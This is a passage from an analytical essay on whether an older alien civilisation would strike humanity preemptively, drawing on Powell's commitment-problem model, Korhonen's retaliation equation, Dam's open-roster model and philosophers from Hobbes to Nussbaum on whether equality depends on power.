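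In a simple version of the model, two sides share something worth 1 in each period, such as the energy and territory that both can reach. Each period counts $d$ times as much as the one before, where $d$ is a little less than 1, so receiving everything for ever is worth $1/(1-d)$. The declining side would win a war with probability $p$ now, but only $q$ next period. The winner keeps everything from then on. War reduces the declining side's payoff by $a$ and the rising side's by $b$.

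Fighting now is worth $p/(1-d) - a$ to the declining side. The most generous peaceful offer that the rising side can make is to give up everything in this period. From the next period, it will insist on at least what it could get by fighting, which is $(1-q)/(1-d) - b$. That leaves at most $q/(1-d) + b$ for the declining side, which will therefore fight if

$$\frac{p}{1-d} - a > 1 + d\left[\frac{q}{1-d} + b\right]$$

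Suppose the discount factor $d$ is 0.9, the declining side's current chance of winning $p$ is 0.99, and each side loses 1 by fighting. If the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, fighting now is worth 8.9 to it and the best peaceful offer is worth 6.4, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.9, peace can be worth up to 10, so it accepts. The threshold is about 0.78, and it fights if its chance will fall below that. This agrees with Powell's general result that the declining side fights when the rising side's position improves in one period by more than a war would destroy.

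A slower shift in power can avoid war because the rising side can keep making concessions as the balance changes. If the same fall from 0.99 to 0.5 were spread evenly over ten periods, no single step would be big enough to cause a war. Powell credits Fearon with showing that peace can last when capabilities change at a constant rate.

A superintelligence could turn humanity's slow rise into a sudden one. Any response from Case A would take at least a century to arrive, so a rise that took 80 years would be complete before Case A could respond, even though humans would have had plenty of time to debate every stage. Case A could not negotiate a small adjustment at each stage, as two countries on Earth might.

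Patience makes the declining side more willing to fight. If $d$ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, that side fights even if its chance of winning will fall only to 0.9, because war is now worth 98 and peace at most about 91. A species that plans for millions of years would give a lot of weight to any lasting loss of power. Ou makes the opposite point about repeated dealings, where patient civilisations cooperate more easily because each cares more about the future benefits of peace. Patience therefore helps if both sides expect to remain able to punish each other, but not if one of them expects to become permanently weaker.

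The early Cold War shows that a strong motive doesn't always lead to a strike. Kuusela and Roy mention that after the Second World War, many Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a substantial nuclear arsenal. The United States didn't, even though it was the only nuclear power until 1949. Its first few dozen bombs could not have eliminated the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe. Many Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. In the model, these considerations give a lower $p$ and a higher $a$. Case A might have a much higher $p$ against present-day humans, and nobody knows how it would feel about killing them.

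*War as a Commitment Problem* describes another reason to attack: deterring a rival year after year may take more resources than trying to remove the threat. Case A might have to guard against humans for as long as both species lasted, and one successful strike could seem to require much less. But if it already maintained defences against everyone else, guarding against humanity would take few additional resources.

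Powell's model also assumes that both sides want the same things. Case A uses one star, and humans would have billions of others. They might never have a reason to take Case A's, and Case A might be happy to leave them the rest. A strike would then protect it only against human malice or carelessness, or against a superintelligence that didn't do what humans wanted. Case A might still take those risks seriously, but it would have less to lose from humanity's rise than a country that shares a border and a coalfield with its rival.

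### Could a strike arrive in time?

A preventive strike has to arrive before humans have spread too widely for it to finish them off. Light from Earth has to reach the attacker, the attacker has to prepare, and the weapon has to make the journey. If the attacker is at a distance $D$, its weapon travels at speed $v$ and its preparations take time $P$, it needs

$$\frac{D}{c} + \frac{D}{v} + P \le W$$

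where $c$ is the speed of light and $W$ is the time between humans becoming detectable and humans spreading out of reach.

Suppose this window is 150 years, the weapon travels at half the speed of light and the attacker needs no time to prepare. The attacker can then be at most 50 light years away, which is Case A's distance. The BBC began regular television broadcasts in 1936. If Case A noticed them in 1986 and launched at once, its weapon would arrive in 2086, just as the window closed. With 30 years of preparation, the limit falls to 40 light years. About 2,000 stars lie within 50 light years, in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion.

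The answer depends greatly on what the attacker waits to see. The table assumes no preparation time.

| What the attacker reacts to | Window (years) | Greatest distance at half light speed (light years) | Greatest distance at 90% of light speed (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in Earth's air | About 500 million | About 170 million | About 240 million |
| Early television | 150 | 50 | 71 |
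| The first solar collectors in space | 31 | 10 | 15 |

Armstrong and Sandberg's machines need 31 years to surround the Sun with solar collectors, after which they can start launching probes. An attacker that waited for such clear evidence of a superintelligence would have to live very close to Earth to strike before the probes leave, and fewer than a dozen star systems lie within 10 light years. The attacker in Case A is too far away, because even at 90 per cent of light speed its weapon would arrive about 75 years after the first probes could have left.

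A rapid rise therefore gives a stronger civilisation more reason to strike and less time to do it. In Powell's model, the declining side fights with its current chance of winning. Between stars, its chances would depend on how strong the target was when the weapon arrived, and by then the target may have had a superintelligence for decades. Korhonen thought this kind of uncertainty would discourage attackers, especially since a failed strike could leave angry survivors.

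To be fairly sure of success, the civilisation in Case A would have to attack on much weaker evidence, such as radio signals, city lights or the presence of life. Most of the species it destroyed might never have become dangerous. A selfish civilisation might accept that if each strike took few resources. One with scruples would have to weigh the deaths it would certainly cause against a threat that might never appear.

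Case B, the expanding civilisation, can't stop humanity from afar. If its border is 300 million light years away, 900 million years would pass between a change on Earth and the arrival of a weapon travelling at half light speed. At that speed, the civilisation would do about as well to keep expanding and deal with humans when the two met.

### Why is Earth still here?

Anyone with a good telescope could have detected life on Earth long before humans existed. Oxygen reacts with rocks and would largely disappear from the air if plants and microbes stopped producing it, so an atmosphere with a lot of oxygen and some methane is a fairly good sign of life. Earth's atmosphere has had plenty of oxygen for roughly 500 million years. A cautious civilisation anywhere in the Galaxy could have sterilised the planet in that time, but none did.

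Smith makes a similar objection to the idea that civilisations can easily hide. Space is mostly transparent, so an advanced species can look for its neighbours without waiting for a radio message. He estimates that seeing details one centimetre across on a planet 10 light years away would take linked telescopes spread as wide as Saturn's orbit, which he thinks nobody will build. But much coarser images would be enough. By the same calculation, telescopes spread over about 240,000 kilometres, less than the distance to the Moon, could in principle show features one kilometre across from 50 light years away. Smith argues that if strong civilisations wanted to kill every potential rival, they would check every star, and humans would already be dead. If the strong civilisations are all hiding too, it's unclear which ones would be doing the killing.

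If a strike takes so few resources that it is worth using on any civilisation, however friendly it seems, a very patient species might also strike planets that could produce a civilisation. A defender of the Dark Forest argument could reply that planets with life are common and technology is rare, so destroying every living planet would waste effort, but this conflicts with the claim that strikes take few resources. If strikes instead take many resources, or are likely to attract attention, even a young technological species may not be worth attacking.

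A better reply is that living things can ask why their planet survived only if it did survive. Even if hunters had sterilised nine tenths of the living planets in the Galaxy, any species like ours would still find itself on one of the rest. Earth's long history is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It does count against hunters so thorough that they leave nothing alive, because a galaxy full of them would contain no young species.

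### Weapons that are already waiting

An attacker could avoid the long journey by sending machines to every star in advance. A probe in the Solar System could see a change on Earth within hours and respond without waiting for instructions. In Case A, the stronger civilisation would then not need to attack on weak evidence. Its probe could watch for thousands of years and do nothing unless humans began to build something dangerous.

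*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) notes that one self-copying probe would be enough to start a fleet that explored the whole Galaxy in much less time than Earth has existed. A species could therefore place weapons throughout the Galaxy without leaving home. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) applies game theory to the "deadly probes" scenario, in which such machines wait near other stars and destroy new civilisations. The scenario is also a possible answer to Fermi's question of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

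A probe would have advantages over a projectile launched from 50 light years away. It would only need to defeat humans while most of them lived on one planet, and it could start with a small intervention, such as wrecking the first self-copying machine. It would not have to kill anyone if it could stop humans from spreading. The probe might succeed even if it were far less powerful than a mature humanity, as long as it acted early enough.

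Releasing such a fleet would also be a large risk for its makers. The probes would have to keep working, and keep the same goals, through an enormous number of copies over hundreds of millions of years. Forgan modelled what might happen if copying errors turned some probes into predators that hunt the others. A different error could make the probes attack their makers, or the makers' descendants around another star, whom they might mistake for a new civilisation. A species that wanted this protection out of caution might decide not to release the probes for the same reason. It would also know that another species' probes might already be watching for self-copying machines.

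No probe has interfered with humans in any way they have noticed. Humans have used radio for more than a century and exploded their first nuclear weapon in 1945, so a probe set to attack at either of those signs would have had plenty of time. But humans have never built a machine that copies itself from raw rock or launched a ship that could settle another star. Probes meant to stop rivals would probably wait for one of those developments, since a species can do little to others until it reaches them. The lack of interference so far is therefore no evidence about how such probes would respond to either development.

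## How does the choice change if unseen civilisations may be watching?

Whether it uses a waiting probe or a projectile fired from 50 light years away, an attacker has to consider that some of its victims may survive and look for it. Civilisations it has never noticed may also see the attack and decide that the attacker is a danger to them.

### Survivors

Korhonen argues that an attacker can be sure of success only if it wipes out the other species completely. Survivors would know that somebody was willing to kill them across interstellar space, and would have a strong reason to strike back. He estimates that 5,000 people, growing in number by 1 per cent a year, could repopulate the Earth to seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years at 1 per cent, or 700 at 2 per cent, but either is a short time for an attacker that wanted to be safe for millions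 of years.

A superintelligence could make the recovery much faster. Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying machines would need 31 years to surround the Sun with collectors. Suppose a superintelligence had hidden a set of these machines, and a copy of itself, somewhere in the Solar System. In Case A, the attack might kill every human, and the attacker would see that it had succeeded 50 years later. By then, the collectors could have been running for almost two decades.

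An attacker could leave armed machines behind to hunt for survivors, but this would make the attack more complicated and less certain to work. Korhonen sums up the attacker's problem in one equation. The chance of being attacked in return is

$$P = 1 - (p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4)$$

where

- $p_1$ is the chance that the attacker has identified the right targets,
- $p_2$ is the chance that it hits them hard enough,
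- $p_3$ is the chance that this permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and
- $p_4$ is the chance that no other civilisation is able and willing to attack the attacker.

If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of the four, it still has an 18.5 per cent chance of being attacked. At 90 per cent, the chance is 34 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each.

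Korhonen compares this with nuclear deterrence on Earth, where one analysis assumed that the threat of losing ten cities would deter either the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's people. If the threat of losing that many people would deter a government, a nearly one-in-five chance of losing their home planet should make most attackers hesitate.

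The equation probably overstates the risk because it treats every failure as certain to bring a counterattack. Survivors might have no weapons, or might stay quiet for fear of a second attack. The equation also leaves out the danger of waiting. A civilisation that saw a 30 per cent chance of humans destroying it later might attack now despite an 18.5 per cent chance of retaliation.

### Witnesses

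The last term in Korhonen's equation is about third parties. A civilisation that destroys a neighbour without provocation is a threat to everyone else, so a witness might attack it first. The aggressor may know nothing about the witness, including how strong it is.

Korhonen thinks that other civilisations nearby may be a greater danger to an attacker than its victim is. He calculates that a million civilisations spread evenly through the Galaxy would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker's information would then be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived, which might give the victim time to spread into space and arm itself. If civilisations were much closer together, the victim would not have that time, but many more civilisations would be near enough to see the attack.

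A witness could also belong to the same species as the attacker or the victim. Korhonen considers this more likely than a witness from a third species, since technological species are probably rare and one species may have many colonies. Witnesses from the attacker's own species matter most for Case B, which holds hundreds of thousands of galaxies. If its settlements near the border exterminated humanity, other settlements might wonder whether they would be next. They might also fear revenge from human survivors, who might not distinguish between the parts of Case B.

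But a strike could be hard to see. If all the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had come out as light within one second, the Sun would have looked about one part in 4,000 brighter. The flash from a one-tonne projectile at 90 per cent of light speed would be about 800 times fainter than that. A distant witness would have to be watching closely at the right moment to see either flash. Dust in the air and radio silence would last longer, but they could also result from a natural impact or a war among the victims.

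An attacker also can't be sure that its target is as weak as it looks. Korhonen imagines a 16th-century raider who sees sails off a modern beach and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. He adds that a powerful civilisation might watch over a weak one, or fake the signals of one, as bait to draw out anyone hostile. Humanity's radio signals could look like bait to a suspicious neighbour. Even if there were no trap, a neighbour that thought one was reasonably likely would be discouraged from attacking.

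### One neighbour suggests many

Jebari and Asker argue that if humans found a civilisation nearby, they should conclude that there are many others they haven't found. Suppose we thought it equally likely that the Galaxy contained 1,000 civilisations or 10 million, scattered at random. The chance that at least one was within 50 light years would be about 1 in 15,000 if there were 1,000, and almost 1 in 2 if there were 10 million. Finding Case A would therefore move the odds from even to more than 7,000 to 1 in favour of the larger number. At that number, roughly 670 civilisations would be within 500 light years of Earth.

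This inference assumes that civilisations arise independently. If life had spread between neighbouring stars, or an older species had seeded both planets, having one neighbour would tell us much less about the rest of the Galaxy.

If there are many civilisations nearby and none has attacked Earth, something may be holding them back. Jebari and Asker conclude that the Hobbesian trap would not arise if both sides assumed the other was unlikely to attack. In Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's two-party game, the players have no outside civilisations to learn from. However, Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that Jebari and Asker leave open what the restraining mechanism is.

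Any mechanism that restrains civilisations from attacking would have to be very reliable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes a similar point about theories that all civilisations hide or destroy themselves, since even a 1 per cent failure rate would leave plenty that we should have noticed. Likewise, if the mechanism restrained 99 per cent of the 670 civilisations within 500 light years, six or seven would still be willing to attack. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* questions a related assumption, that alien civilisations all share one motive for keeping out of Earth's sight. Until we find a neighbouring civilisation, we don't need such a mechanism to explain why nobody has attacked us, because *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* also finds that we could quite easily be alone in the Milky Way.

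Humanity's safety also depends on why any watching civilisations have not attacked. If they hold back because strikes usually fail or because witnesses punish attackers, humanity might still be safe after it built a superintelligence. But if they have left Earth alone only because nothing on it could hurt them, humanity would lose that protection as it became dangerous, and the long peace before then would give no warning of the change.

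### An open roster

Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, examined how unseen civilisations affect the decision to strike. In this model, a civilisation has located a neighbour, meaning that it believes it could damage the neighbour by attacking. It faces an open roster, so it can never know that its list of other civilisations is complete. It wants to survive for as long as possible, and it can take one of three courses:

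- strike the neighbour repeatedly until the neighbour is gone
- collaborate with the neighbour
- do neither

Dam divides time into a first step and $n$ later ones. Each step lasts about as long as a nearby civilisation would take to learn of an act and respond to it, which for Case A and Earth would be at least a century. Dam scores each course of action by the expected number of steps that the deciding civilisation survives to begin. Unseen civilisations can attack the deciding civilisation, help it survive, or strike its neighbour.

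Suppose one course is better than another if no unseen civilisation acts. Dam proves that it remains better on average, whatever else the deciding civilisation believes, as long as the probability $w$ that an unseen civilisation acts satisfies

$$w \le \frac{m}{m + a(n-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of expected steps by which the better course leads when no unseen civilisation acts. The term $a$ is the chance that the deciding civilisation survives a step in which nobody attacks it, and $n$ is the number of later steps.

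The proof limits how much difference unseen civilisations could make. Nobody attacks in the first step, and actions take effect in the next. Any course that isn't immediately suicidal therefore gives the civilisation the first step and a chance $a$ of reaching the second. After the second step there are $n-1$ more, and even with perfect help the civilisation reaches each of them with a probability of at most $a$. Unseen civilisations could therefore put the favoured course behind by at most $a(n-1)$ steps. That course leads by $m$ steps with probability $1-w$ and trails by at most $a(n-1)$ with probability $w$, so it is ahead on average if $(1-w)m > wa(n-1)$. Rearranging this gives the formula.

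### Striking a known aggressor

The case for striking should be strongest against a neighbour that will certainly attack. In Dam's example, this neighbour attacks in every later step, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the deciding civilisation. A strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour. The deciding civilisation also has a 10 per cent chance of dying from other causes in each step, so $a$ is 0.9.

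Over two later steps, if no unseen civilisation acts, striking gives an expected 2.63 steps out of three and doing neither gives 1.91. Striking's lead, $m$, is about 0.72, but unseen civilisations could put it behind by up to 0.9. The threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. The table shows how the threshold changes with a longer horizon.

| Later steps, $n$ | Lead from striking, $m$ | Most by which striking could fall behind, $a(n-1)$ | Threshold |
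|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

Even if its enemy is certain to attack, a civilisation that plans 200 steps ahead can ignore unseen civilisations only if it puts the chance that any of them will act below 4 per cent. The threshold falls because striking removes one enemy but none of the other dangers, which would probably kill the civilisation within about ten steps anyway. An unseen helper could in principle protect it from those dangers for all 200 steps.

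The figure of 0.039 therefore depends on an extremely capable helper. If unseen civilisations would never help, the threshold is about 0.47 for all three horizons. The 0.039 figure also depends on a 10 per cent risk of dying in each step, which is far too high for a civilisation that has lasted a million years. If that risk were 1 in 10,000, the threshold over 200 steps would be about 0.47 even with perfect help. For an old species like Case A, the useful result is that the threshold stays below one half, not that it falls almost to zero.

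The threshold can be higher than one half if every unseen civilisation is far away. Over six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen civilisation can respond before the fifth step. If each step lasts a century, this requires that there be no unseen civilisation within about 250 light years. Case A may have good reason to believe this after watching the nearby stars for a million years, but in Dam's model it can't be certain.

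A probability above the threshold means only that some possible belief about the unseen civilisations would favour another course, so striking can still be right. Dam proves this with a world in which an unseen civilisation destroys the aggressor before it can attack. The unseen civilisation then protects the deciding civilisation if the deciding civilisation has done nothing, and attacks it if it has struck. But a civilisation that thought there was a 60 per cent chance of outsiders acting, and expected them to do the same thing whatever it did, would still be right to strike the known aggressor.

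The same limit applies to peaceful choices. If a neighbour is certain to collaborate in return, which removes the other dangers, the threshold for collaborating is 0.459 over 60 later steps. If unseen civilisations would never help but might be near enough to respond in the next step, the threshold for collaborating rises to 0.85, while the threshold for striking or doing neither stays below one half. Collaboration can therefore be justified despite more worry about hostile outsiders than a strike can. But Dam's result assumes that the deciding civilisation knows its neighbour completely, and Case A could not know humanity that well.

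### How a strike could make the attacker safer

Hidden enemies can make striking more dangerous, because a strike reveals the attacker's position, but Dam gives an example in which being revealed helps.

The deciding civilisation has a harmless neighbour and two hidden enemies. The strong enemy already knows where the deciding civilisation is, and its attack has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. The weak enemy doesn't know, and its attack has a 10 per cent chance. Each enemy can attack once and values only the destruction it causes itself.

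If the deciding civilisation does nothing, the weak enemy never finds it. The strong enemy attacks it, because it can expect to destroy 0.891 units by doing so and only 0.847 by attacking another civilisation. The deciding civilisation then survives for an expected 1.97 of the seven steps.

If the deciding civilisation strikes its neighbour, the weak enemy discovers it and attacks first. This attack will probably fail, but if it succeeds, the strong enemy will have nothing left to destroy. That possibility reduces what the strong enemy can expect from attacking the deciding civilisation to 0.803, which is less than 0.847, so it goes elsewhere. The deciding civilisation is expected to survive for 4.87 steps. Dam calls this displacement. It differs from deterrence because the deciding civilisation never threatens either enemy.

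The example depends on an unlikely coincidence. The strong enemy's other target must be worth between 0.803 and 0.891, or the strong enemy would make the same choice either way. The weak enemy must also attack just before the strong one. No civilisation could sensibly plan on this, and a hidden enemy that attacks only those who strike is just as easy to imagine. But nothing the deciding civilisation has seen rules out either case, so it can't know whether striking or restraint would keep it alive longer, and Dam therefore recommends neither.

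### What earlier work assumed

Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of whether to strike first and found that ten assume a known set of players. The ten include work by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, work by Kuusela and Roy, and Powell's model of a declining state and a rising one. Their results still hold where everyone who could act is known. The sixteen aren't a representative sample, because Dam used the nine treatments of interstellar strikes he found and chose seven from conflict theory that seemed closest to the question.

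Dam discusses Chao Yu, who argued in *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015) that more advanced civilisations may be watching any attack. Yu concluded that a civilisation that discovers another is safest if it reduces its contact with the outside and doesn't try to observe or eliminate the other.

The remaining three use games or simulations. *Dark Forest Theory* includes a penalty for strikes that third parties may see. Kwan Hong Tan's *When does a Dark Forest emerge?* (2026), as Dam describes it, simulates a galaxy in which civilisations come and go, and those near an attack become more hostile. Tan concludes that a Dark Forest develops only under some conditions. But Tan's attackers consider only the target's retaliation, so the simulation can't show whether fear of witnesses would restrain them. It also assumes that onlookers become more hostile.

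### Would witnesses fear humanity more?

Witnesses may not want to protect humanity. Korhonen warns that the ability to travel between stars can look like a threat, and a civilisation hundreds of light years away might have as much reason as Case A to worry about a species that had just built a superintelligence. In Dam's model, unseen civilisations can strike the neighbour or help the striker, so they can make an attack more or less attractive.

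The third game-based treatment shows how onlookers could make things worse for a newcomer. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Dam, Navarro and Pereau, 2026) describes a planet that many civilisations want destroyed. Each gains $v$ if anyone destroys it, but only a civilisation that attacks loses $c$, so each hopes that another will do it. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches $1 - c/v$, which is 99 per cent if $c$ is 1 per cent of $v$. This assumes that they all want the planet destroyed, and the main uncertainty is whether they would want that for Earth.

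Much would depend on whether a witness expected to be attacked next. According to Dam, *First They Came for the Others* (Yeon-Koo Che and colleagues, 2026) models one attacker and two possible victims. The attacker can attack them one at a time only if the bystander thinks its own chance of being next is low enough. Suppose Case A had left hundreds of slower civilisations alone for a million years and then attacked a species that was dismantling Mercury. A witness that wasn't growing quickly might feel safe, and might even be grateful.

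The witness would be less likely to feel this way if Case A struck early. If Case A's weapon arrived in 2086, before humans had built any collectors around the Sun, a witness 300 light years from Earth would see the result in 2386. By then it could have received about 150 years of radio and television from Earth, with no sign that humans were about to become dangerous. It would never see the superintelligence that the strike had prevented. Unless the witness shared Case A's fears about what humans might have built, it would see Case A as a civilisation that had killed billions of people for having transmitters, which the witness might have too.

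The civilisation in Case A could wait for clearer evidence, which would make witnesses more likely to accept its strike. But if it waited until it saw the first solar collectors, its weapon would arrive decades after the first probes could have left, so the strike would also be more likely to leave survivors.

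## Does being treated as an equal depend on being able to do harm?

A civilisation that spares humanity only because witnesses might punish it has not accepted humans as equals, and it might attack if it became sure that nobody was watching. Humanity would be safer with a species that recognised humans as equals, because that species would respect their claims and keep its agreements with them even when it could avoid punishment for doing otherwise. But several philosophers have argued that the strong owe such treatment only to those who can hurt or help them. If they are right, humanity might have to become dangerous before an older species would treat it as an equal.

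### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), based human equality on how easily people can kill one another. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. Nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, so everyone has a reason to accept rules that limit everyone alike. He added in a later chapter that people should acknowledge one another as equals even if nature has made them unequal, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

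The same equality can lead to the Hobbesian trap. Hobbes thought that when two people want the same thing and have equal hopes of getting it, the most reasonable way for each to stay safe is "anticipation", or overpowering the other first. The power to do harm therefore gives a neighbour both a reason to make peace and a reason to attack. Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks a promise. Case A and humanity would have no such ruler, just as the kings of Hobbes's time had none. He compared those kings to gladiators pointing their weapons at each other.

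David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species living among humans that could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice. They could have no property rights against us, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

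Hume's reason was that justice exists because it is useful. People need rules about property when goods are limited and they have to deal with one another. Equal power would therefore not be enough for justice. Two equally advanced civilisations 50 light years apart would owe each other no justice as long as each had all the stars it wanted and neither could reach the other. If both learned to launch projectiles at each other, a rule against doing so would be useful to both.

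David Gauthier turned a similar idea into a theory of rational choice in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). When everyone pursues their own interest, they often end up worse off than if they had all accepted some limits. Two neighbours who arm against each other both pay for weapons, and neither is safer. Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent should be willing to keep agreements with others who will keep them too, because people won't make agreements with someone who is known to cheat.

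This works only if agents can tell who is trustworthy. Suppose it is worth 1 to cheat someone who cooperates, 2/3 to cooperate with each other, 1/3 if neither cooperates, and 0 to fall victim to a cheat. A share $k$ of the population cooperates with anyone who seems trustworthy, and the rest always cheat. If two cooperators identify each other with probability $a$, and a cheat fools a cooperator with probability $b$, cooperators do better than cheats when

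$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{1+k}{k}$$

If half the population cooperates, cooperators have to identify each other at least three times as often as cheats fool them. Even if nearly everyone cooperates, $a$ has to be about twice $b$. Gauthier thought people could manage this because they can partly see through one another. *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, a German critique, calls that assumption overly optimistic. The prospects look much worse between stars. If Case A could not tell honest species from dishonest ones at all, $a$ and $b$ would be equal, and cheating would always do better on these numbers.

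Gauthier's theory also gives no protection to those who have nothing to offer, and he accepted that this excludes animals and people born with severe disabilities. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, defends a more inclusive version. He argues that it can require decent treatment for many animals and may give some beings more standing than others. An older species that agreed with Cohen might rank humans above whales but below itself.

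### What this would mean for humanity

Humans today are to Case A roughly what Hume's weak creatures are to us. Humans can't hurt it, and they have little it could want. If it left them alone out of kindness, they would keep the Earth by its permission.

A superintelligence that could build interstellar ships would change this by letting humans retaliate against Case A and bargain with it. A promise to stay away from certain stars could be worth a great deal, but only from a species that can reach them. Humans would remain close to the position of Hume's creatures in relation to Case B even with a superintelligence, though they could do local damage near the border. Hobbes's weak man could find allies against a strong one, but allies spread over hundreds of millions of light years could hardly agree on a plan.

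Humanity would also have to survive the period while it was gaining power, when a frightened neighbour would have the reason Hobbes gave for striking first but not yet much reason to make peace. So even if being treated as an equal does depend on power, it doesn't follow that humans should arm themselves as fast as they can.

### Reasons to respect the weak

Immanuel Kant thought that a being's standing comes from reason, not strength. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a rational being has dignity and is irreplaceable. He concluded that nobody may use a rational being merely as a tool.

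Kant meant this to hold for all rational beings, wherever they live. In a 1798 book, he imagined a planet whose inhabitants could only think aloud and so could hide nothing from one another. He doubted that they could live in peace unless they were as pure as angels. Gauthier's theory suggests that they could, because no cheat could fool anyone there.

Even if Case A agreed with Kant, it might consider humans too irrational to qualify, as Kant considered animals. Christiano (2014) examines a similar problem among humans, who differ in their ability to reason. One solution is to accept that a more rational person has a somewhat higher status. The other is to set a threshold above which differences in rationality, like differences in talent, don't affect status. Christiano is not fully satisfied with either, but leans towards the threshold. Humans would be much better off with a threshold,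 because a species a million years ahead could outrank them on any scale. If Deutsch is right that minds make only one great jump, to being able to understand any explanation, that jump would be a natural place for the threshold.

Bonnie Steinbock's *Speciesism and the idea of equality* (1978) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's view that the claim to equality does not depend on intelligence, moral capacity or physical strength. For Singer, a being's interests count if it can suffer, and similar interests count equally. An alien who agreed would give human pain the same weight as its own. It might still not accept humans as partners in an agreement, just as people can oppose factory farming without treating pigs as partners in one.

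Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, thought Hume's conditions for justice were too narrow, because love and compassion, as well as mutual advantage, hold people together. She mainly criticized the political philosopher John Rawls. Nussbaum (2005) pointed out that although Rawls drew on Kant, he imagined a contract between parties with roughly equal power and resources, an idea he traced to Hume. Such a contract leaves out animals and people with severe disabilities. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum asked instead what each kind of creature needs to live well in its own way. On her approach, humans would have a claim to the Earth, not just permission to stay there.

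A follower of Hobbes could reply that Kant and Nussbaum describe how the strong ought to behave, while humans need to know how Case A will behave. Gauthier wanted reasons that would move even an agent with no sympathy for anyone, and compassion can't move such an agent. Kant would answer that reason can. If an alien expects others to respect its goals because it is a rational being, consistency requires it to respect the goals of other rational beings. But the alien could say that it cares about its goals because they are its own, and philosophers still disagree about whether that would be a mistake in reasoning. The follower of Hobbes is also guessing, because saying that an unknown species acts only out of self-interest is a claim about its psychology.

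### Learning to be enemies or friends

Hobbes assumed that without a common ruler, each side has to prepare for the worst. The political scientist Alexander Wendt disagreed in *Anarchy is What States Make of It* (1992). Britain had nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, but Americans worried about Soviet missiles and not British ones. Wendt concluded that whether a state feels threatened by another's weapons depends on what their past behavior has taught them to expect of each other. He argued that states that look out only for themselves have also learned to do so from past dealings, and that the lack of a world government doesn't force them to.

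Wendt uses contact with aliens as an example. He thought that we would be on high alert, but couldn't estimate the chance of an attack until we saw what they did. If they arrived with a thousand ships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as enemies. If a single ship appeared and its crew seemed to say they came in peace, we would probably try to reassure them too. Each side would interpret the other's acts and respond to them, and after enough rounds they would become friends, rivals or enemies.

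A defender of Hobbes would object that one wrong guess could be fatal. Wendt replied that this is true even among neighbours in the same town, and that nobody could live in a society where everyone acted on the worst possibility. He admitted that an aggressive state can force the others to arm, and that if only two states exist, the victim has to defend itself or suffer. The damage an aggressor does to relations among the other states depends on when it appears. If they have already learned to trust one another, they may unite against it.

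Interstellar distance makes Wendt's process very slow. In one week of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev exchanged about ten letters. Ten letters between Earth and Case A, each answering the one before, would take 500 years. Humans might build their first interstellar ships long before then.

But Case A could learn from what humans do as well as from what they send. It might watch how the strongest human countries treat the weakest, and later whether human probes stop well short of its own star. Seeing humans hold back for centuries when they could have expanded would be better evidence than any promise, but Case A would have to be willing to wait for it.

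### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a much stronger mind would bargain with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don’t trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) thinks this comparison gets the reason wrong. Ants could do many jobs worth paying for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that they would work for about $5 worth of sugar, and they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People can kill ants but can't force them to do this work.

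Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and because they may lack the memory to keep a commitment for even five minutes. She was writing about humans and future AI systems, but the argument applies equally well to humans and an older species. Humans can understand an offer, remember it and hold one another to it. She also thinks trade needs very few shared ideas. Even if all we could tell ants was to leave the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

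Such trade can happen across a wide gap in power. In Africa, wild birds called greater honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people break open the nests and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported an experiment with honey-hunters in Mozambique, who call the birds with a special trill and grunt. Compared with other sounds, the call roughly doubled the chance that a bird would guide them and tripled the chance that they would find a nest. People cooperate with honeyguides because each can signal to the other, even though the birds can't hurt them.

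But the honeyguide has no say in the terms. Some Hadza hunters in Tanzania bury or burn the leftover wax, which keeps the bird hungry and willing to guide them again. A human cheated like this could complain, refuse to work or take revenge. So understanding makes a deal possible, but the weaker side's share depends on what it can do if the deal is unfair.

Humans might also run out of things to sell. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans can at some point, though perhaps not as soon as they become powerful. Case A may have reached that point long ago. Humans could still offer not to interfere with it, and Case A would value that offer more if humans were able to interfere.

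### Japan and Ethiopia

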